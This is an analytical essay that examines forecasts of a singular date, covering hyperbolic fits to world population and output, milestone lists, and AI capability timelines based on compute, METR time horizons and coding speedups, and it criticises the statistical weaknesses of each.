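The two physicists hoped to narrow down the singular date by including cycles, which are waves around the main curve that get shorter as the date approaches, each lasting a little over a third as long as the one before. Similar waves appear in models of breaking materials and, according to the physicists, before stock market crashes. Including the waves reduced the typical error of the population fit by a factor of about four. But the curve now had seven adjustable constants instead of four, and the population series is short, so the fit would have improved whether or not the waves were real. The physicists also noted that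 all figures for past centuries come from statistical models, so part of the pattern in the data may be a result of the demographers' smoothing.

The ± 10 comes from the population data alone. Johansen and Sornette refitted the curve to eight versions of the series, most made by cutting a few points off the beginning or the end. Seven fits gave dates within ten years of 2052. The eighth, fitted to data ending in 1970, gave a date outside that range, and they left it out. This is a useful check on whether the result depends on single data points, but it does not estimate the total error.

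The economic evidence is looser. For world output, they tried 2040, 2050 and 2060 in turn instead of fitting a date, and found that each described the data satisfactorily. They also fitted the logarithm of output instead of output itself, so their economic curve is far more explosive than their population curve and doesn't really follow the same equation. For the Dow Jones, they discarded most of the candidate fits because the constants fell outside the ranges seen in earlier crashes. The best of the five remaining fits gave 2053. That fit projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index ended 2020 at about 30,600, so the projection was too high, though not terribly so over twenty years.

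### World output with chance built in

Roodman used gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The series begins at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so for most of its length this is a population series expressed in dollars. It is therefore not independent evidence of the acceleration seen in population data.

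A simple curve that goes to infinity in 2047 fits these figures very closely. But fitting such a curve means treating history as a fixed path with errors scattered around it, so a terrible century has no effect on the next one. In Roodman's model, output changes at every moment by an amount that depends on its size, as in the growth equation, plus a random amount whose effects carry forward. After something like the Black Death, the economy is smaller, and because growth depends on size, it also grows more slowly. Economists use the same kind of mathematics to price stock options. It handles unevenly spaced data well, which matters here because the first two figures are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

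Roodman's model also gives a range of possible dates instead of a single one. Roodman simulated many alternative histories, starting from the world economy of 10,000 BCE. In one of the first twenty, output exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median date of the explosion was 1527. When the simulations started from actual output in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 16 years either way. That range is for the median, so output in a single history can explode outside it. Roodman says only that, under the fitted model, an explosion is all but inevitable by the end of the century.

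Infinite output remained almost certain in Roodman's model after he added chance, though he had hoped this would make it merely possible. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the probability that output never becomes infinite was about 1 in 100 million, and starting from 2019 it was too small to be meaningful. The calculation allows for bad luck in history and for imprecise estimates of the model's four constants, but it assumes that the equation has the right form.

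The model's most valuable feature is probably that it allows that form to be tested. Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, simulated the next 120 years, and compared the results with what happened. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. In the same test for later dates, output was also above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but it was low compared with the simulations at all four data points since 1990. If the equation were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. But growth was faster than the model predicts for a long period during industrialization, and has been slower more recently. The real uncertainty must therefore be larger than 16 years, and the recent errors suggest a later date or none.

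The curve puts gross world product at $500 trillion in 2037, compared with $74 trillion in 2019. Reaching that level would take average growth of about 11% a year for 18 years.

Other fits to world output gave a date that has already passed without a singularity. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) mentions that the political scientist Rein Taagepera got a singular date of 2005 from the estimates available in 1976, and that Korotayev's group later got 2005 again from a newer series. Fits to output alone have therefore given 2005, 2047 and about 2050, depending on the data and the equation.

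### Turning a list of events into a date

Another group of forecasts starts from lists of turning points, such as the first multicellular life, the first stone tools, farming, printing and nuclear energy. A well-known graph in Kurzweil's 2005 book shows, for each event, how long ago it happened and how long it took until the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to decades, and on logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil described the pattern as exponential and did not calculate a date from it. (The 2045 date comes from computing power.)

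The physicist Alexander Panov did calculate one, in 2003, from a separate list of 20 "biospheric revolutions". Panov estimated that each gap was 2.67 times shorter than the one before. If a gap lasts g years, all the gaps after it then add up to

g/2.67 + g/2.67² + g/2.67³ + … = g/1.67

This is about 0.6g, so infinitely many further revolutions fit within that time after the last known event. The table applies this rule to the later entries on Panov's list, using the midpoint wherever Panov gave a range.

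| Gap | Length (years) | Singular date it implies |
|---|---|---|
| First empires and the age of Buddha and Socrates (650 BCE) to the early Middle Ages (515) | 1,165 | 1213 |
| Early Middle Ages to printing and manufacture (1500) | 985 | 2090 |
| Printing to steam and electricity (1835) | 335 | 2036 |
| Steam and electricity to the information revolution (1950) | 115 | 2019 |
| Information revolution to the collapse of the communist bloc (1991) | 41 | 2016 |

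The implied dates seem to converge, as they would for almost any list that ends with short gaps, because the date always falls a fraction of a gap after the last entry. Panov fitted the rule to the whole list and got a date of 2004, one year after he first presented the work.

Korotayev, who studies long-run social change in Moscow, used a more flexible method. It turns each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 events a year, and then searches for the singular date t* that makes the rates fit

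rate = C/(t* − t)^β

The best fit to Panov's list had C = 1.886, β = 1.01 and a singular date of 2027. The best fit to the list behind one version of Kurzweil's graph had C = 2.054, β = 1.003 and a date of 2029. When β is 1 and C is close to 2, each milestone arrives after about half the time remaining before the singular date. Milestones therefore come about once a millennium two thousand years before that date, and about once a century two hundred years before it. Population doublings in von Foerster's formula follow the same rule.

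Both curves account for more than 99.8% of the variation in the rates. However, the rates span about eight orders of magnitude, and over such a range even a curve that typically missed by a factor of two would account for about 98% of the variation on a logarithmic scale. The fits are better than that, so there is a real regularity in the lists, but it has very little to do with the date. For an event a million years ago, moving the singular date from 2029 to 2129 changes the time between the event and the singularity by only 0.01%. Events from billions of years of evolution therefore support the shape of the curve but can't show whether the date falls in this century or the next. The date depends on a handful of events since the Middle Ages. For example, Panov's list ends with a 41-year gap only because it includes the fall of communism in the same series as the Cambrian explosion.

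### Do recent events only seem more frequent?

Modis, who compiled the list that Kurzweil used, is unusually candid about its sources in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). Modis collected 302 events from fifteen timelines, only twelve of which were independent. One timeline came without dates, so Modis supplied them, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and one was a biology professor's class assignment. Only Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar" covered the whole period with dates. Modis looked for clusters of events and reduced them to 28 milestones, each dated by the average of its cluster. As a result, the list dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to about 55 million years ago instead of 66 million.

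Someone told Modis that Facebook belonged on the list of milestones because it was as important as the internet. Modis wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either, and whether the acceleration in milestones might be an illusion. We know more about recent events than distant ones, and fewer events stand out the further back we look. Modis thought this alone would be enough to explain the apparent acceleration.

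Suppose that important events have always happened at a steady rate, but that an event's chance of being listed is inversely proportional to its age. An event 2,000 years ago is then ten times less likely to be listed than one 200 years ago, and the gaps around it are ten times longer. The rate of listed events is a constant C divided by the number of years before the present, which is Korotayev's equation with the list-maker's time as the singular date. A list would therefore give a date close to when it was compiled, whether that was 1800 or 2000. Modis's method may have added to the effect, because the time intervals used to find clusters are wider further in the past. Ten events spread over ten million years can count as a single milestone if they happened long enough ago.

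Korotayev at first had similar doubts about which events the two lists included and how they were dated, but changed his mind because the lists have so little in common. Modis worked in Geneva from English-language sources. Panov worked in Moscow from 30 references, of which 18 were by Russian scientists and 9 were Russian translations. Their bibliographies share no sources, and neither man knew of the other's work. Modis's list has 27 entries, after Kurzweil dropped the Big Bang, and Panov's has 20. Only the origin of life has more or less the same name and date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten events and Panov seven, and few of them match. Even so, nearly the same equation fits both lists, with singular dates two years apart.

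This is a good answer to the charge that one person's taste produced the curve, but a much weaker answer to Modis's afterthought. Two people writing around 2002 would both know far more about the nineteenth century than about the Jurassic, and so would everyone they cited. A shared bias of this kind would produce what Korotayev found, lists of different events that thin out in the same way. To rule it out, someone would need a measure of importance that works equally well for bacteria and for steam engines. Modis proposed one, the change that an event brings multiplied by the time until the next event. But Modis then assumed that all the milestones were equally important and used the gaps to work out how much change each one brought, so the measure cannot show whether the right events are on the list.

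### Whether milestones and population are one process

For Korotayev, the strongest evidence that the acceleration is real is that milestones and world population follow the same curve. He reports a calculation by Alexey Fomin that suggests a reason. During human history, population grew roughly 2.5- to 2.8-fold between one of Panov's revolutions and the next. In von Foerster's formula, when population is multiplied by 2.7, the remaining time is divided by 2.7. If a revolution comes each time population grows by that factor, the gaps between revolutions must shrink by the same factor, which is almost exactly what Panov found.

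*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* objects that the hyperbola describes the number of people in the population data but the number of events per year in the milestone data, where the running total grows much more slowly. In the paper's derivations, new milestones can come from combining existing elements in groups of any size, whereas population growth depends on combinations of two people. Korotayev accepts that the curves differ, and Fomin's link is an attempt to connect them. However, this link only covers the human part of the record. There were no people during the first three or four billion years, so those milestones would need some other mechanism that happened to produce the same curve.

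The same paper warns against using its fitted constants for long-term prediction. The step-by-step version of its model never reaches infinity on a fixed date, for the same reason that Ord's feedback loop with a minimum generation time doesn't. The smooth curve is a good approximation when the singular date is many years away, but it gets worse as that date approaches, which is the period forecasters care about.

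### Modis's case for an S-curve

Modis does not think the milestones lead to a singularity, even if the acceleration is real. In nature, growth that looks exponential usually turns out to be the early part of a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that accelerates and then slows towards a ceiling. Its rate of growth is proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. Early on, the growth still to come hardly changes, because almost all of it remains, so the curve is nearly exponential. The two curves differ by 15% only when the logistic curve has reached 13% of its ceiling, which leaves room for just a sevenfold increase.

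Kurzweil answers that one technology's S-curve gives way to another's, so the overall trend continues. Modis replies that the successive curves add up to a larger S-curve, which also levels off. Modis may be right, but his claim is hard to test because any slowdown can be read as the end of a curve and any recovery as the start of the next. In 2012 he expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of the population within ten years, then pause before a new curve began. By 2023 about two-thirds of the world's population was online.

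Estimating the ceiling from the early part of a curve is also very difficult. Modis fitted a logistic curve to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

For the milestones, Modis fitted both kinds of curve to the amount of change per event. The logistic version fitted slightly better, which Modis calls a weak argument, and it put the fastest change in the mid-1990s. The two versions forecast very different futures, and Korotayev's equation gives a third if someone extends it past the last event on the list, the internet and the human genome in 1995. (Korotayev would not, and expects a slowdown instead.)

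| Milestone after 1995 | Modis, exponential | Korotayev's equation | Modis, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | 2009 | 2012 | 2033 |
| Second | 2015 | 2020 | 2078 |
| Third | 2018 | 2024 | 2146 |
| Fourth | 2020 | 2027 | 2270 |
| Fifth | 2021 | 2028 | 2515 |

The exponential version has failed, since it predicted milestones every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. Choosing between the other two is harder. Korotayev's hyperbolic equation requires three or four events since 1995 as important as the industrial revolution, while the logistic curve requires none before the 2030s. Counting the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks and the 2022 release of ChatGPT as two milestones would favor Korotayev's equation, but treating them as early signs of a single milestone still under way would favor the logistic curve.

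## Whether earlier data pointed to the same century, and what happened after 1960

If forecasters get dates near their own lifetimes because they know recent events best, then a forecaster in 800 or 1800 would have got a date soon after that year. Some writers on population and economic growth claim instead that people in almost any age could have calculated a date in or near the 21st century. In their view, the date reflects the course of history and has little to do with when the forecaster lived.

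### What Charlemagne could have calculated

In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues wrote that, with their equation and the population evidence of his time, Charlemagne could have predicted the singular date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They called the calculations simple but did not show them.

Even taken at face value, the figures are weaker evidence than they seem. An error of 300 years either way gives Charlemagne a range from 1727 to 2327, and the 21st century is only a sixth of it. The errors are about 24% of the time remaining for Charlemagne, 26% for Elizabeth and 13% for Napoleon. The later observers come closer largely because the predicted date is nearer to their own time.

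With b = 1, two population figures are enough for a rough check. If population grows from N1 to N2 in T years, the hyperbola through both points reaches infinity

T·N1/(N2 − N1)

years after the second one. The table applies this rule to the population estimates that Kremer used. Each observer compares the population of the time with that of about a thousand years earlier.

| Observer | Earlier population (millions) | Population at the time (millions) | Singular date | Von Foerster's range |
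|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian, 2000 BC | 14 | 27 | about 920 BC | – |
| Roman, AD 1 | 50 | 170 | about 420 | – |
| Charlemagne, 800 | 150 | 220 | about 2940 | 1727–2327 |
| Elizabeth I, 1600 | 200 | 545 | about 2180 | 1917–2137 |
| Napoleon, 1800 | 220 | 900 | about 2120 | 1997–2057 |
| Von Foerster, 1960 | 265 | 3,019 | about 2050 | 2017–2037 |

The dates forecast by the Egyptian and the Roman passed long ago. Charlemagne's date is about nine centuries too late, because population hardly grew during most of the first millennium. The dates settle near the present only from about 1600 onward.

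These estimates are crude and depend heavily on the starting point. A Roman who looked back only to 200 BC would have got 1500 instead of 420. Von Foerster's better result for Charlemagne is probably due partly to low figures for ancient times. His curve puts population at the time of Christ at 95 million, compared with Kremer's 170 million, and a lower starting figure makes early growth look faster. The calculations also assume that every observer had the equation and modern estimates of world population, which none of them did.

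Scott Alexander extended the claim back to ancient Egypt in *1960* (2019), an essay he labelled "very speculative". His graph plots how long the world economy took to double at different times in history, and the points lie close to a straight line leading to the early 21st century. According to Alexander, an Egyptian, a Roman, a medieval Burgundian, a Victorian and a Stalinist Russian would each have predicted that date from the data of their own time, give or take a century or two.

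But the graph cannot show this, because its horizontal axis counts the years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale. Alexander calls 2020 an arbitrary choice. Moving the endpoint to 2520 would increase the distance from 2000 BC by only 12%, which is barely visible on such a scale. The early points would therefore line up about as well for a singularity in 2520. He adds that the pattern looks similar with the size of the economy replacing years on the axis. That is some evidence that growth sped up as the economy got larger, but a graph of growth against size contains no dates.

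If one hyperbola described all of history, every observer would find the same date. Saying that any age could have found it therefore amounts to saying that a single curve fits the whole record. Fitting the early and late parts of the record separately and comparing the dates would test this.

### A faster curve after 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko made this comparison with population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, used the equation

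dN/dt = N/T + N²/C

The first term is exponential growth, and the second is the hyperbolic feedback with b = 1. While population is small, the first term dominates and growth is almost exponential. The second comes to dominate as population rises, and a smaller C makes it stronger.

For the years up to 1700, the best fit had T = 2,800 years and a singular date of 3130. If growth had stayed on that curve, there would be about 0.8 billion people today, a tenth of the actual number. For 1700 to 2000, Yakovenko needed a second curve, with C about a quarter as large and a singular date of 2030. The two curves cross in 1693.

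Someone who knew population history up to 1700 would thus have expected the singularity in the fourth millennium. That error is far larger than the 110 years that von Foerster and colleagues gave for a hypothetical forecast by Elizabeth I a century earlier. The date is also much later than the 2180 in the table above, partly because the exponential term accounts for some of the growth that a pure hyperbola treats as acceleration. With data only up to 1700, the choice between two reasonable equations can move the date by most of a thousand years.

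The later date is firmer, but the data don't fix it to a single year. Yakovenko notes that 2040 and 2050 also allow decent fits to the data up to 2000. He chose 2030 because only an early date works with his formula for the slowdown since then. His hyperbola also gives 3.1 billion people in 1950, when the actual number was about 2.5 billion. The data from 1700 to 2000 point only to roughly the first half of this century.

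Yakovenko attributes the faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. In support, he shows that population and carbon dioxide in the air rose in proportion from 1700 to 2000. This is weak evidence that fossil fuels caused the faster growth at the start of the period, because 1693 is about two decades before the first practical steam engine, and half of the increase in carbon dioxide came after 1987. New crops from the Americas, or recovery from the wars of the seventeenth century, may have started the change before coal sustained it.

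Alexander disagrees that there was a break. Following a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he argues that a hyperbola always looks flat for a long time and then steep, so a sharp rise after 1800 does not require a new curve. On this view, total output kept growing along its old path, and the Industrial Revolution only caused that growth to raise incomes instead of population, as in Kremer's full model.

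In Roodman's back-tests, output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of the model's predictions, which favours a break in the trend. If the model were right, any three given results would all be that high about once in a thousand times. The prediction for 1870 was based on data that included the fast growth up to 1820, and growth still exceeded it.

The same model raises a deeper problem for the claim about Charlemagne. Even a forecaster in 10,000 BCE who used constants fitted to all the data up to 2019 would have got a median date of 1527, five centuries early. Dates in individual simulations varied by thousands of years, although all of them followed essentially the same equation. When plagues and lucky inventions have lasting effects, each good or bad century moves the expected date, so people in different ages should not get the same answer.

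The claim holds for a shorter period. Population figures for 1700 and 1800 alone give a singular date of about 2010, and those for 800 and 1800 give about 2120. So from Napoleon's time until 1960, someone with this equation and good data would have got a date within about a century of von Foerster's. The regularity is real, but it covers 160 years instead of five thousand, and growth after 1700 accounts for most of it.

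### Population since 1960

According to Roodman, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved. Yet Shendruk finds that von Foerster's formula gave the right population until the 1990s. The table shows how both can be true. The formula's values are for the middle of each year, and growth is the annual average since the previous row.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Actual relative to formula | Growth, formula | Growth, actual |
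|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | +7% | – | – |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | +12% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +11% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | +4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.1 | −12% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | −38% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| 2025 | 131 | 8.2 | −94% | 18% | 1.1% |

During the 1960s, population grew faster than the formula predicted and rose to about 12% above its curve. The formula's growth rate overtook the actual one in the mid-1970s, but population stayed above the curve for almost twenty more years. In 1990 it was still slightly above, though growing only three-quarters as fast as the curve. Population then fell below the curve, and the gap widened quickly because the formula's growth rate keeps rising while the actual one keeps falling.

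People date the formula's failure differently mostly because they are measuring different things. Alexander calls 1960 the last year in which the equations held, but that is too early, since population grew faster than the formula required for more than a decade afterwards. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), dates the failure to around 1993, when the actual total fell below the formula's. In *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, Willms reports that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, but found that the data up to 2010 no longer supported the model. The original estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%, and by that standard population did not fall clearly below it until about 1998.

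The delay misled people at the time. Umpleby's bibliography in *Papers on World Population* lists a 1975 *Science* article titled "Is Doomsday on Target?" and a 1987 article titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The second title was correct about total population, but the growth rate had been below the formula's for over a decade, so anyone who compared the rates could have seen that the population's lead over the formula was shrinking.

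The demographic transition caused both the lead and its loss. In the mid-twentieth century, medicine, sanitation and better food supplies cut death rates in much of the world while birth rates stayed high, so population grew unusually fast. This growth seemed to confirm the formula, but the formula stopped fitting after birth rates fell too. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children".

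The formula reaches infinity on 13 November 2026. A month before that date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, gave the world's population as about 8.3 billion, a number the formula had passed in 2004. DeGeurin calls the prediction "dead wrong" and notes that demographers in dozens of countries now worry about too few births. On 12 November, the BBC asked the mathematician Sarah Hart for her opinion. Hart (2026), in *News just in*, credits the 1960 paper with one sound point, that people can think their way around limits that stop bacteria.

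Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, objects to treating it as a failed forecast. Von Foerster and colleagues ended by proposing a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold population steady by cutting the average family to just over two children, and mentioned taxes on larger families as one way to do it. Rocha takes their larger point to be that extrapolation fails in systems that regulate themselves. This is a fair reading of the ending, but they also wrote that they could predict doomsday to within about ten years. Whether or not they meant the equation as a joke, its prediction about population was wrong.

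World output may now be repeating population's pattern. Roodman's smooth curve, which goes to infinity in 2047, reaches $500 trillion ten years before that date and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. Those two points determine the rest of the curve, which gives about $31 trillion for 2000, when actual output was about $37 trillion, and $79 trillion for 2019, when it was about $74 trillion. Output therefore went from well ahead of the curve to slightly behind it, as population did between 1980 and the mid-1990s. By 2019 the curve was rising by over 6% a year, whereas output had grown by less than 4% a year since 2000.

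### What the break means

Population growth would eventually have stopped following the hyperbola even if nobody had chosen smaller families. On von Foerster's curve, the annual growth rate is about 1 divided by the number of years left before the singularity. It reaches 4% in 2002, which is about as fast as even the fastest-growing countries of the twentieth century, such as Kenya, ever grew. Yakovenko makes a similar argument from the length of human life. The time population took to grow substantially was about 300 years three centuries ago and 200 years two centuries ago. Once that time gets close to a single lifetime, the process has to change, because people cannot have children and grandchildren arbitrarily fast.

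Johansen and Sornette, quoted by Roodman, say that singularities are never real but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Some think the turn away from the curve was itself that transition. A change of regime did happen within a human lifetime of the singular date. The shift to smaller and richer families may have changed ordinary life as much as farming did.

However, a curve that goes to infinity is certain to fail before it gets there, so the failure alone does not confirm the prediction. The equation did not indicate that the change would come from parents choosing smaller families, and famine or war would have fitted the prediction equally well. Good and Vinge were also forecasting a different event, so if the demographic transition counts as a success for the population curve, the curve no longer agrees with their forecasts.

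A simpler reading is that the acceleration ended because smaller families broke Kremer's loop between technology and the number of inventors. Alexander makes the point with tractors, which can replace farm workers but "can't invent things". Output can keep growing without the loop, but there is no longer a reason for the growth rate to rise, which matches the steady growth of recent decades. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, considers it reasonable to expect world growth to settle at 2.5% a year or less, since population growth should slow or stop by 2100 and fewer countries will still be catching up.

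The latest evidence on births suggests that the old loop is unlikely to return. An analysis reported in IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) concludes that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility", meaning that people have too few children to replace themselves. Population can keep rising for decades after that point because so many people are still young. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde finds that the recent decline is concentrated in low- and middle-income countries, and in *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It* (2026) he attributes it to features of modern life that make it easy to have no children and expensive to have a third. If this is right, poorer countries will not restart the acceleration by growing as Europe did in the nineteenth century.

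Straus, in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, reports research finding that lower birth rates have not reduced output. This does not conflict with the explanation above, because a country with few children can keep growing by using ideas from elsewhere, as Belgium does in Kremer's example. The loop once made world growth accelerate, and steady output in countries with low birth rates does not restore that acceleration. A stronger objection is that the number of researchers has not tracked population. Alexander notes that a rising share of the population does research, which may have softened the slowdown, but that share cannot rise forever.

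The remaining possibility is that the acceleration has only paused. Roodman says it is hard to know whether the slowdown is permanent or "merely a century-scale pause", and notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. Kremer's figures include pauses this long. Population was about 190 million in the year 200 and only 200 million in 600, and it fell slightly between 1200 and 1400. Growth resumed both times and eventually became faster than before.

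The comparison is weaker than it looks, because during those pauses better harvests still led to more births. Disease and war held population down, and it recovered when they eased. Today rising incomes no longer lead to more births, so waiting will not restore the feedback, and something new would have to replace the missing researchers. For Alexander, as for Roodman, that would be AI, which could let people turn money into research again. This is plausible, but the timing would then depend on when machines can do research, and neither the medieval population figures nor the old curve's date of 2026 helps predict that.

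## Dates obtained from progress in AI

If AI is to replace the missing researchers, forecasters need to know when machines will be able to do their work. Most estimate this by extending a trend to a threshold, as Kurzweil did. They first used the speed of computers, later the amount of computation needed to train an AI system, and most recently the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. The newer measures are more closely related to the ability to do research, but forecasters still have to guess the threshold.

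### Computers as fast as a brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated the brain's computing power from that of the retina, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Moravec knew from robot vision programs that each detection takes about 100 instructions, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times larger, which gives 100 trillion (10^14) instructions a second. In 1998 Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. In 1988 he had used a figure ten times lower and expected a supercomputer to match the brain by 2010 and a personal computer to do so by 2030.

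The hardware forecast was good. By 2022, a graphics card costing less than $2,000 could do around 100 trillion simple calculations a second. But nobody could turn one into a human-level robot, because knowing the speed of a brain doesn't help anyone program a machine. Moravec had assumed that software would keep up, since AI programs had tended to improve whenever researchers got faster computers.

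Vinge based his window of 2005 to 2030 on the same hardware trend, but he did not calculate the dates. He wrote only that a date outside the window would surprise him. He also noted that some scientists believed single neurons do much more computing than most people assume. If they were right, the computers of 1993 could have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and closing that gap would take about 50 years if speed doubled every 18 months. Vinge thought that hardware progress might then level off before the gap closed, and that the singularity might never happen.

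*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites Kurzweil's dates of about 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. Kurzweil estimated that imitating a brain takes 10^16 calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure, and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. His 2029 date leaves most of a decade after that for the software. By 2045, $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations a second, so a trillion dollars would buy 10^35. That is a billion times the combined 10^26 of ten billion human brains, hence the "billion times more powerful" in Kurzweil's definition. If the definition had only required machines to equal those brains, the same spending would have given a date in the early 2020s.

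### The cost of training

Running a brain-sized program is useless until someone has trained it. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, therefore estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra looked for comparable amounts in biology:

- **A human lifetime.** A brain that does 10^15 operations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10^24 operations.
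- **Evolution.** All the nervous systems in the history of animal life did perhaps 10^41 operations.
- **Training a brain-sized neural network.** These estimates lie between the other two. They depend mostly on how long the network must wait to find out whether an action worked.

Cotra gave most weight to the neural network estimates, 5% to the lifetime figure and 10% to evolution, and left a 10% chance that none of these amounts of computation would be enough. She then projected how much computation the largest project could afford each year, given falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets. The probability of transformative AI by a given year is the probability that the computation required is within that amount. The median date was about 2050, and the probability by 2100 was nearly 80%.

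In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% probability by 2030. The main reason was a lower threshold. Cotra now thought that an AI able to automate AI research would be enough, because other changes would soon follow, and that training such an AI might take less computation.

The range from 10^24 to 10^41 operations covers 17 orders of magnitude, so the biology narrows the answer down very little. Developers passed the lower end around 2022 without getting human-level AI. This approach depends most on the assumption that computation is the main thing missing. If it is, someone will find the right training methods soon after the necessary computing power becomes affordable. Otherwise, the calculation gives at best an earliest date.

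### The length of tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures ability more directly. Skilled people complete a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they take is used to measure each task's difficulty. AI systems then try the same tasks. They succeed less often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline. The task length at which a system succeeds half the time is its *time horizon*. A horizon of five hours means that the system completes about half of the tasks that take an expert five hours, however long the system takes.

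In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time of the longest horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By early 2026, according to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 110 days. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called this prediction much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from five for its predecessor. The 12-hour estimate was rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

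The table extends the trend from a 12-hour horizon in February 2026. It shows the year the horizon would reach each of three possible thresholds, for both the recent doubling time and the older one.

| Required task length | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | 2027 | 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | 2028 | 2030 |
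| A hundred working years | 14.0 | 2030 | 2034 |

The last threshold is 1,200 times the first, but it postpones the date by only three to six years. Errors in measuring the horizons change the date even less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% when the human data are treated differently. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but with a four-month doubling time, that would shift the date by about five months.

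It is harder to know whether the tasks measure the right thing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may have inflated the trend while horizons were rising from two minutes to 30, but it cannot explain the fast growth of 2026, when horizons were already hours long.

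The horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a horizon of years to decades at the end of 2026 for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The forecast drops to hours or days if AI has to succeed 90% of the time instead of half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report METR's latest results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using a test suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), growth remains exponential for some abilities, but models are weaker at work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real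 work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. This supports Ord's point that task length can keep growing while important abilities are missing.

### From coding speed to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, publishes the most detailed model of this kind and revises its dates every few months. The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. At the time, the forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

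Their current model forecasts *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train AI, adjusted for better algorithms. They must also estimate how much effective compute would make an "Automated Coder" possible, meaning an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They first based this estimate on time horizons. But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to use how much AI already speeds up programmers.

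A simple version of this method uses three numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log2(19), or about 4.2 doublings, over about 21 months. The next table changes one number at a time.

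| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Required speedup is 32 times | 25 | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
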